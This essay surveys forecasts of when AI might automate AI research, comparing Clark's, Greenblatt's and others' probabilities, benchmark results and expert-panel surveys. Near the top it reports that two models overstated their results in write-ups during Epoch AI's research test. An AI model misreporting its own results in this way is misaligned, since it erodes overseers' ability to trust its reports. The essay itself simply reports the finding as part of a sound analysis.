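Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) comes closer to the work that speeds up AI. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

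This result is a problem for Clark's premise in a way that the rejected papers are not. Clark describes AI research as people varying what works and keeping what scores better. In this case the gain could be measured, and the models still found little of it. However, Fable 5's 2% may partly reflect the limits that Anthropic had placed on it. The result also concerns only one method, and models might find plenty of the other small improvements through which a company makes progress.

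Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent one like it. Any test of this type will have the same problem within months, because each new model is trained on papers published since the last one. METR has run into a related problem with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

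### Telling good ideas from bad ones

The AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tries to measure something close to it by having models choose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

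*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reran the test. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it. The decline since August could easily be noise. But if taste improved with general capability as fast as a quick takeoff requires, newer models should have done noticeably better. The lack of improvement lowers the probability of both a very fast takeoff and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

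Other measurements support the opposite conclusion. According to gentic.news, when Anthropic compared next steps in research sessions, the model's suggestion beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas would work.

These results may not conflict. An experiment soon shows whether a next step was good, so a company can train a model on thousands of examples. The labels in *TASTE* are experts' opinions of whole proposals, which no quick experiment can check. If Greenblatt is right that AI gains taste slowly except where companies train it directly, the results should look roughly like this. They would also look like this if the test were flawed because the experts' preferences poorly predicted which proposals would succeed.

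### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

None of these studies measures how much AI speeds up a company's research overall. Greenblatt gave his best guesses in *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026). He thought AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. He thought it made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

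The gain shrinks at each of three steps. Engineering is only part of the work people do. That work is only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

Within engineering, the slowest stage soon limits the overall pace. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Many companies now have AI review the code too, but Greenblatt thinks this leaves them with code that nobody fully understands.

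Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. Greenblatt thinks such answers come from asking how much longer current work would take without AI, which he considers a natural but misleading question. Since getting AI, people have taken on more of the tasks it is good at, including many they would once have skipped as not worth the trouble.

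An engineer who works 40 hours a week might use AI to finish work that would take her 160 hours by hand, and so report a fourfold gain. But 110 of those 160 hours are for extra charts and tools that are worth only as much to the company as 14 hours of her ordinary work. She would have done the other 50 hours of work anyway. The company therefore gets the equivalent of 64 hours of ordinary work from a 40-hour week, a gain of 1.6 times. Greenblatt would instead ask her how much faster she would have to work without AI to be just as well off. In April he thought people might answer anything from 3 to 20 when asked how many times longer their work would take by hand, while the right answer to his question was about 1.6.

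METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers on this subject. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI automated all of it.

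Greenblatt thought Anthropic exaggerated its staff's gains, but he also thought it greatly underestimated what a real gain of that size would do. Anthropic had written that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40 times. In his Redwood Research post on the fourfold claim, Greenblatt estimated that about 5 times would be enough. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8 times.

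| Estimate | How much faster staff would have to work to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understood it | About 8 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |

The events of the autumn favour Greenblatt on this point. If METR is even roughly right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, then 40 was far too high, unless staff productivity also rose about tenfold in half a year. It is less clear whether he was right about productivity. In April he estimated that AI sped up engineering at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. By his own formula, METR's central estimate implies that AI is now worth almost as much as staff working four times as fast. Productivity may have risen that quickly as models improved, the formula may understate the benefit of extra labour, or METR's estimate may be too high.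 Only the first two explanations would give him reason to forecast earlier dates or a faster takeoff.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

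The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but companies attach commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Forecasters therefore have reason to think that a company that says it has not reached a threshold may be close to it.

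### What would separate Clark from Greenblatt

Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is 60% and Greenblatt's is 26%. More progress in coding won't settle this disagreement, because both expect it. In a reply to readers of Import AI, Clark wrote that he was very confident about huge further improvements in engineering and that there was little evidence on big, paradigm-shifting insights. He and Greenblatt differ on how far AI can get without better judgment, and on how soon its judgment will improve.

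The gap between Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts for the end of 2028 should narrow if the event has not happened by the end of 2027, even if neither learns anything else. Clark gives 30% for the end of 2027 and 60% for the end of 2028, so his probability for the later date should fall to about 43% (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points). Greenblatt's 26% should fall too. If 8 of those 26 points are for dates before 2028, for example, he would be left with about 20%, and the gap would shrink from 34 points to 23.

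Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If agents regularly satisfied the original authors by the end of 2027, Greenblatt would have good reason to move his forecast towards Clark's. If agents completed nearly all their engineering tasks by then but still wrote papers that experts rejected, Clark's forecast would depend entirely on his claim that building a successor takes little original thought. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. If AI clearly can't do this by then, Clark's forecast would have only six months left to come true.

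Clark also expects a model well below the frontier to train its own successor, as a proof of concept, by about May 2028. It would matter a lot whether the model chose what to change or reran a training recipe. Greenblatt could accept such a demonstration without changing his forecast much, since small models are cheap to train and easy to check. The absence of one would be stronger evidence, because a company that can't automate a small model's development is unlikely to automate a frontier model's by December.

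Company data could help if they covered decisions as well as tasks. Epoch AI suggests tracking what fraction of the work on its list of over sixty research tasks AI has automated. If Greenblatt is right, the ratings for engineering should approach 5 while those for choosing large experiments and interpreting unclear results lag well behind. If Clark is right, the lagging ratings should either catch up by 2028 or turn out not to matter. If they don't matter, models would keep improving quickly even where people had stopped making those choices.

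A company could test this directly by giving the same compute for a month to two similar research groups, one staffed normally and the other run by agents, with people watching only for danger. If the agents made 95% as much progress as the normally staffed group, they would meet Greenblatt's standard. If they made 30% as much but still produced a better model, Clark could correctly say that AI had built its successor without human help, even though research would still be far from fully automated by Greenblatt's standard.

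## How far the numbers differ and why

Published probabilities of something like automated AI research by the end of 2028 range from under 10% to 60%. The table lists the main figures with their dates, though a few are no longer current. The November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher replaced Kokotajlo's August forecast, and the AI Futures Project's dates for Automated Coder moved slightly earlier after April. The table omits Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027 because the company never gave a probability for it.

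| Who, and employer | Date | Event | Number | Assumes automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor by itself | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | No |
| Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | 90% within ten years | No |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | November 2025 | Powerful AI | About 6% by early 2027 | No |
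| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 | No |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring and summer 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | 26% by end of 2028, median around 2030 or 2031 | No |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Summer 2026 | Progress in one year once AI matches top experts at AI R&D | Median of four or five years' worth | Yes |
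| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | August 2025 | More than three years of progress in under one | 60% | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | August 2025 | More than ten years of progress in under one | 20% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | No |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | No |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | No |
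| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | No |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead and co-authors, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | No |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Before April 2026 | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Median two years | Yes, of coding |
| Cotra, METR | 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | No |
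| Alexander, blogger | Before November 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | No |
| Alexander, blogger | Before November 2026 | Time from AGI to AI clearly smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Median four years | Yes, AGI |
| hashcollision, blogger | 2026 | AI improves itself without humans | Under 10% by 2028 | No |

### Which figures can be compared

The two 60% forecasts in the table are about different things, so a person could accept one and reject the other. Clark's is about whether AI will be able to build its successor by a certain date, while Davidson and Houlden's is about how fast progress would be after full automation, whenever that comes.

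Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 26% are much more comparable, because they have the same deadline and neither assumes that AI has already automated anything. But Clark's event is easier to achieve. AI that could replace a company's entire research staff could almost certainly train a successor, so Greenblatt should give Clark's event at least 26%. The difference in definitions would explain the whole gap only if Greenblatt saw a 34% chance that by the end of 2028 AI can build its successor unaided but research would still slow by more than 5% without people. He hasn't estimated this. But his figures for parity and full automation by that date are only four points apart, even though parity is a much weaker milestone, so changing the definition may not change his 2028 numbers much.

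Kokotajlo's August figure is probably a better match for Greenblatt's 30% for parity. Both milestones compare AI working alone with people working without modern AI. Kokotajlo's is somewhat harder because it compares AI with the best researchers in the world, yet he gave it 50% by the same date. Part of this gap is political, since Kokotajlo assumed AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. If he saw a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that pushed the milestone past 2028, his overall probability would be about 40%, still ten points above Greenblatt's.

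Greenblatt's and Cotra's medians for parity are also comparable, and they are close. Clark and hashcollision really do disagree. hashcollision was replying directly to Clark, so hashcollision's under 10% and Clark's 60% are estimates for nearly the same event.

### Combining automation with acceleration

Greenblatt gives a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that three years of progress then happen in one. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of both, though the year of faster progress could come in 2029 or later.

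Nobody has forecast 16%. Greenblatt's median estimate is that the speed-up would produce four or five years of progress in one year, so he presumably gives at least three years a much better than even chance. If he put that chance at 75%, his own forecast would be about 20%.

Starting from Clark's 60% gives 36%, but only if an AI that can train its successor can also do everything else the research staff do. If that were true in half the cases where Clark's forecast came true, the result would be 18%, almost the same as with Greenblatt's number. Either way, the total chance of a threefold acceleration is higher than these results, because progress could speed up that much while people still did essential work.

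### A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a version of the combined question to eight experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who had earned the title through their accuracy in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. Both groups estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

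The experts' 20% is a stronger prediction than it seems next to the 16% above, because the whole acceleration has to happen before 2029, and automation in late 2028 would come too late. If 2027 brought two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace, 2028 would have to bring four.

On the other hand, the 2018–2024 pace may be a low baseline. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did from 2022 to 2024, though some other ways of analysing the data give a smaller speed-up. If effective compute has kept pace with the index, progress might need to speed up only a little more to reach a threefold acceleration, and most of that acceleration would have come from the arrival of reasoning models. The 8% could then be much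 too low even if AI never automated research.

METR and the Institute also asked for estimates assuming AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, so the two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, much less about what would follow. Assuming that AI scored above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, had little effect on either group's estimates, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

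Davidson and Houlden's 60% is about three times these conditional estimates. Some of the difference comes from the pilot's deadline, and some from its weaker condition, since AI could be better than people at month-long projects and still be unable to replace the staff. The pilot also asked about a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, which is roughly Davidson and Houlden's view. Some of the superforecasters remained far more doubtful.

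Eight people are too few for a difference of a few points to mean much. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. Some participants also seem to have understood the acceleration differently than METR intended. The experts mostly took it to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy experts and superforecasters. In its best-known result on rapid progress, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario (Wladawsky-Berger 2025). In that scenario, AI compresses years of research into days and weeks. The 23% is easy to misread as the probability of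 rapid progress. An expert could give that answer while being sure that progress would be moderate, if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would call it rapid.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) also criticises the question for offering only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Someone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario would have had no suitable answer.

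The panel's forecasts for AGI are clearer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. An expert who gave all three answers would put AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Alexander, using a roughly similar definition, gives 50% by 2034.

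LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could automate its own development well before it meets that standard in law or accounting, so a date of 2050 doesn't contradict Clark's forecast. But that date is very hard to reconcile with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, because if AI made several years of progress in one year soon after 2028, it would probably meet LEAP's standard long before 2050.

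Outright sceptics rarely publish a number. The lowest probability for 2028 in the table is hashcollision's "under 10%". Superforecasters gave 8% in the pilot, but for a different event.

### Different readings of the same evidence

Most of these forecasters follow the same benchmarks and company reports. Wiblin lists four open questions that, in his view, separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

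- How many of a researcher's skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?
- Do current models lack something essential, such as original insight, that today's training can't supply?
- How much does training on tasks a computer can check improve AI at tasks it can't?
- Would a shortage of compute hold back progress after automation?

Clark and Greenblatt seem to differ mainly on the first. Clark accepts that AI research needs some creativity but thinks AI may be able to build its successor without radical new ideas, while Greenblatt expects AI's poor research judgment to delay full automation for longer. Greenblatt's argument with Patel was largely about the third. Only the last is directly about the speed-up, so better evidence on the other three could bring people's dates closer together without reducing their disagreement about the speed-up.

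Wiblin gives an anecdote that supports those who doubt that the acceleration would be rapid. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Wiblin says such improvements have only kept progress roughly steady, because the remaining problems got harder. This is one person's recollection and covers only some tasks, but it illustrates how a huge speedup on particular tasks can leave the overall pace of research unchanged.

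The same results can also support different conclusions. In Anthropic's comparison of next research steps, Claude scored 64% in cases where the researchers had taken a wrong turn. Wiblin points out that where they thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time. Both figures come from Anthropic, and AI judged which step was better. The first suggests that a model could catch many mistakes, and the second suggests that it would be a poor replacement for the people making the decisions.

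Timing also accounts for some of the spread. In July, Wiblin saw a jump in Anthropic's capability scores with Mythos Preview, followed by two months at the old pace. He concluded that the jump probably came from training an unusually large model rather than from AI speeding up research, though he warned that he had very few data points. In November, METR examined internal company evidence that Wiblin lacked and reached a different conclusion. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the investigation, the yearly rise in Anthropic's scores had gone from about 15 points to about 29 since October 2025, and METR thought that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain it. Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 26% both predate that report, while the AI Futures Project made its forecast for 2027 in response to it. Comparing the three without regard to their dates exaggerates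 how much they disagree.

### Employers and selection

The highest figure for the end of 2028 comes from a co-founder of an AI company, and working at such a company may make people think rapid acceleration is more likely. The best evidence on this comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier AI companies, four who used to work at one and nine academics.

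The company researchers mostly saw steady improvement of current methods as a clear path to AI that does AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought that major obstacles remained. People who had left the companies held mixed views. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The interviewees' explanations suggest that bias could push estimates up or down. Companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics may be reluctant to raise the subject because they depend on reviewers and grants, and one doctoral student said that doing so risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff also discuss self-improvement regularly, with their leaders' encouragement, while some academics said they had hardly thought about it.

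Company staff also have more relevant experience. One former employee described watching arguments against fast progress fail every couple of years. But several interviewees noted that people who already believed in fast progress were more likely to join a company. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Following the same people before and after they changed jobs would help. If their estimates rose only after they joined, experience or incentives would explain the difference better than selection.

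Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (14%) agreed. They recruited ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations, and another seven for their writing on self-improvement or closely related subjects. People who consider the idea silly were probably less interested in spending an hour on it. A single author devised the categories for the interviews, and an AI model sorted people's positions for the charts.

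Another problem with using the interviews to explain the spread in the table is that Field and colleagues defined ASARA far more weakly than Forethought did, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Some people would say AI already meets this definition. A researcher who in 2025 saw a clear path to AI that met it might still have given full automation by 2028 a low probability.

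The forecasts in the table also don't divide neatly by employment. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and in August he gave a 50% chance of a demanding milestone by the same date as in Clark's forecast. Patel, a podcaster, now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. Similarly, LEAP's superforecasters, who needn't have any background in AI, gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did.

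A better predictor of someone's estimate may be whether they belong to the fairly small circle of people who write about AI timelines. Its members read and often defer to one another. Kokotajlo adjusted his figures towards Lifland's and Greenblatt's, and Alexander borrows much of his view from Lifland. Nearly everyone in the table belongs to that circle or works at an AI company, and people who don't expect a dramatic acceleration have little reason to publish a date for one. The table's average would therefore be a poor estimate of what AI researchers as a whole believe.

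### Unstable judgment

Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 fell by about ten points during 2025 and rose by about as much in spring 2026, and he thinks further reflection alone might change it again. His number and Clark's differ by 34 points, about three times the size of either revision. If Clark's judgment is about as changeable, the two numbers could move considerably closer without any new evidence, but this is unlikely to explain the entire gap.

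LEAP, which has a larger sample, asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where a credit card is a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered again nine months later, the average expert's rating had risen by only 0.2. But among all participants, 15% had raised their rating by more than a point and 11% had lowered theirs by that much, so these large changes mostly cancelled out.

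Some of this movement was probably a sensible response to events, but opposite reactions to the same nine months suggest that much of it was noise. An average of many people's forecasts, like LEAP's, is much less noisy than one person's forecast, although averaging can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own stated uncertainty.

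### Track records

The panelists seem to share a tendency to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and a couple of lucky ones would change the score a lot. But the Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

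Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when experts predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. If that task length kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

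Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders generally overestimated it slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

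Todd's rule can also be applied, very roughly, to Clark's forecast. Clark's numbers imply a median around August 2028, about 28 months after he gave them. Multiplying that wait by one to three gives a date between August 2028 and spring 2033, a range that includes Greenblatt's median for full automation. But Todd's rule describes short forecasts, mostly of things AI was already close to doing, and errors in forecasts several years out might not grow in proportion to the wait.

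The optimists did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which had settled five prominent predictions by September, four of them as failures. The failures included Amodei's prediction about AI-written code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Its results are therefore compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders expected progress to be only slightly faster than it was.

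Over longer periods, forecasters have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Cotra published a model in 2020 with a median of 2050, and she now expects parity in AI research about twenty years earlier than that.

Nearly all the revisions in 2026 have been towards earlier dates, including those by Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel. Wiblin moved his expected dates about a year earlier and now finds fully automated AI R&D in 2028 plausible. He quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who works for the US government, as writing in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

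Most of these people were reacting to the same coding agents and the same measurements by METR, so these are not half a dozen separate pieces of evidence. In 2025, revisions often went the other way, toward later dates. Greenblatt recalls in his August post for Redwood Research that at the start of that year there were reasonable arguments that AI might complete eight-hour tasks by the summer. It didn't, and he moved his forecast later. Wiblin was preparing an episode on why people's timelines had lengthened when the new coding agents came out and changed people's expectations.

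The documented underestimates also involve tasks that are easy to score, mostly coding and exam questions. These underestimates are a good reason to expect Automated Coder earlier than LEAP's panelists would, but a weaker reason to expect AI with good research judgment. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators underestimated how well the agents would do at engineering and slightly overestimated how good the agents' papers would be.

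No forecaster in the table has a track record on full automation or the acceleration after it, because neither has happened. Even at the end of 2028, we won't know for sure who judged better. Suppose Clark had given an event a 60% chance and Greenblatt had given the same event 26%. An observer who had trusted them equally should favour Clark by about 2.3 to 1 if it happened, and Greenblatt by a little under 2 to 1 if it didn't.
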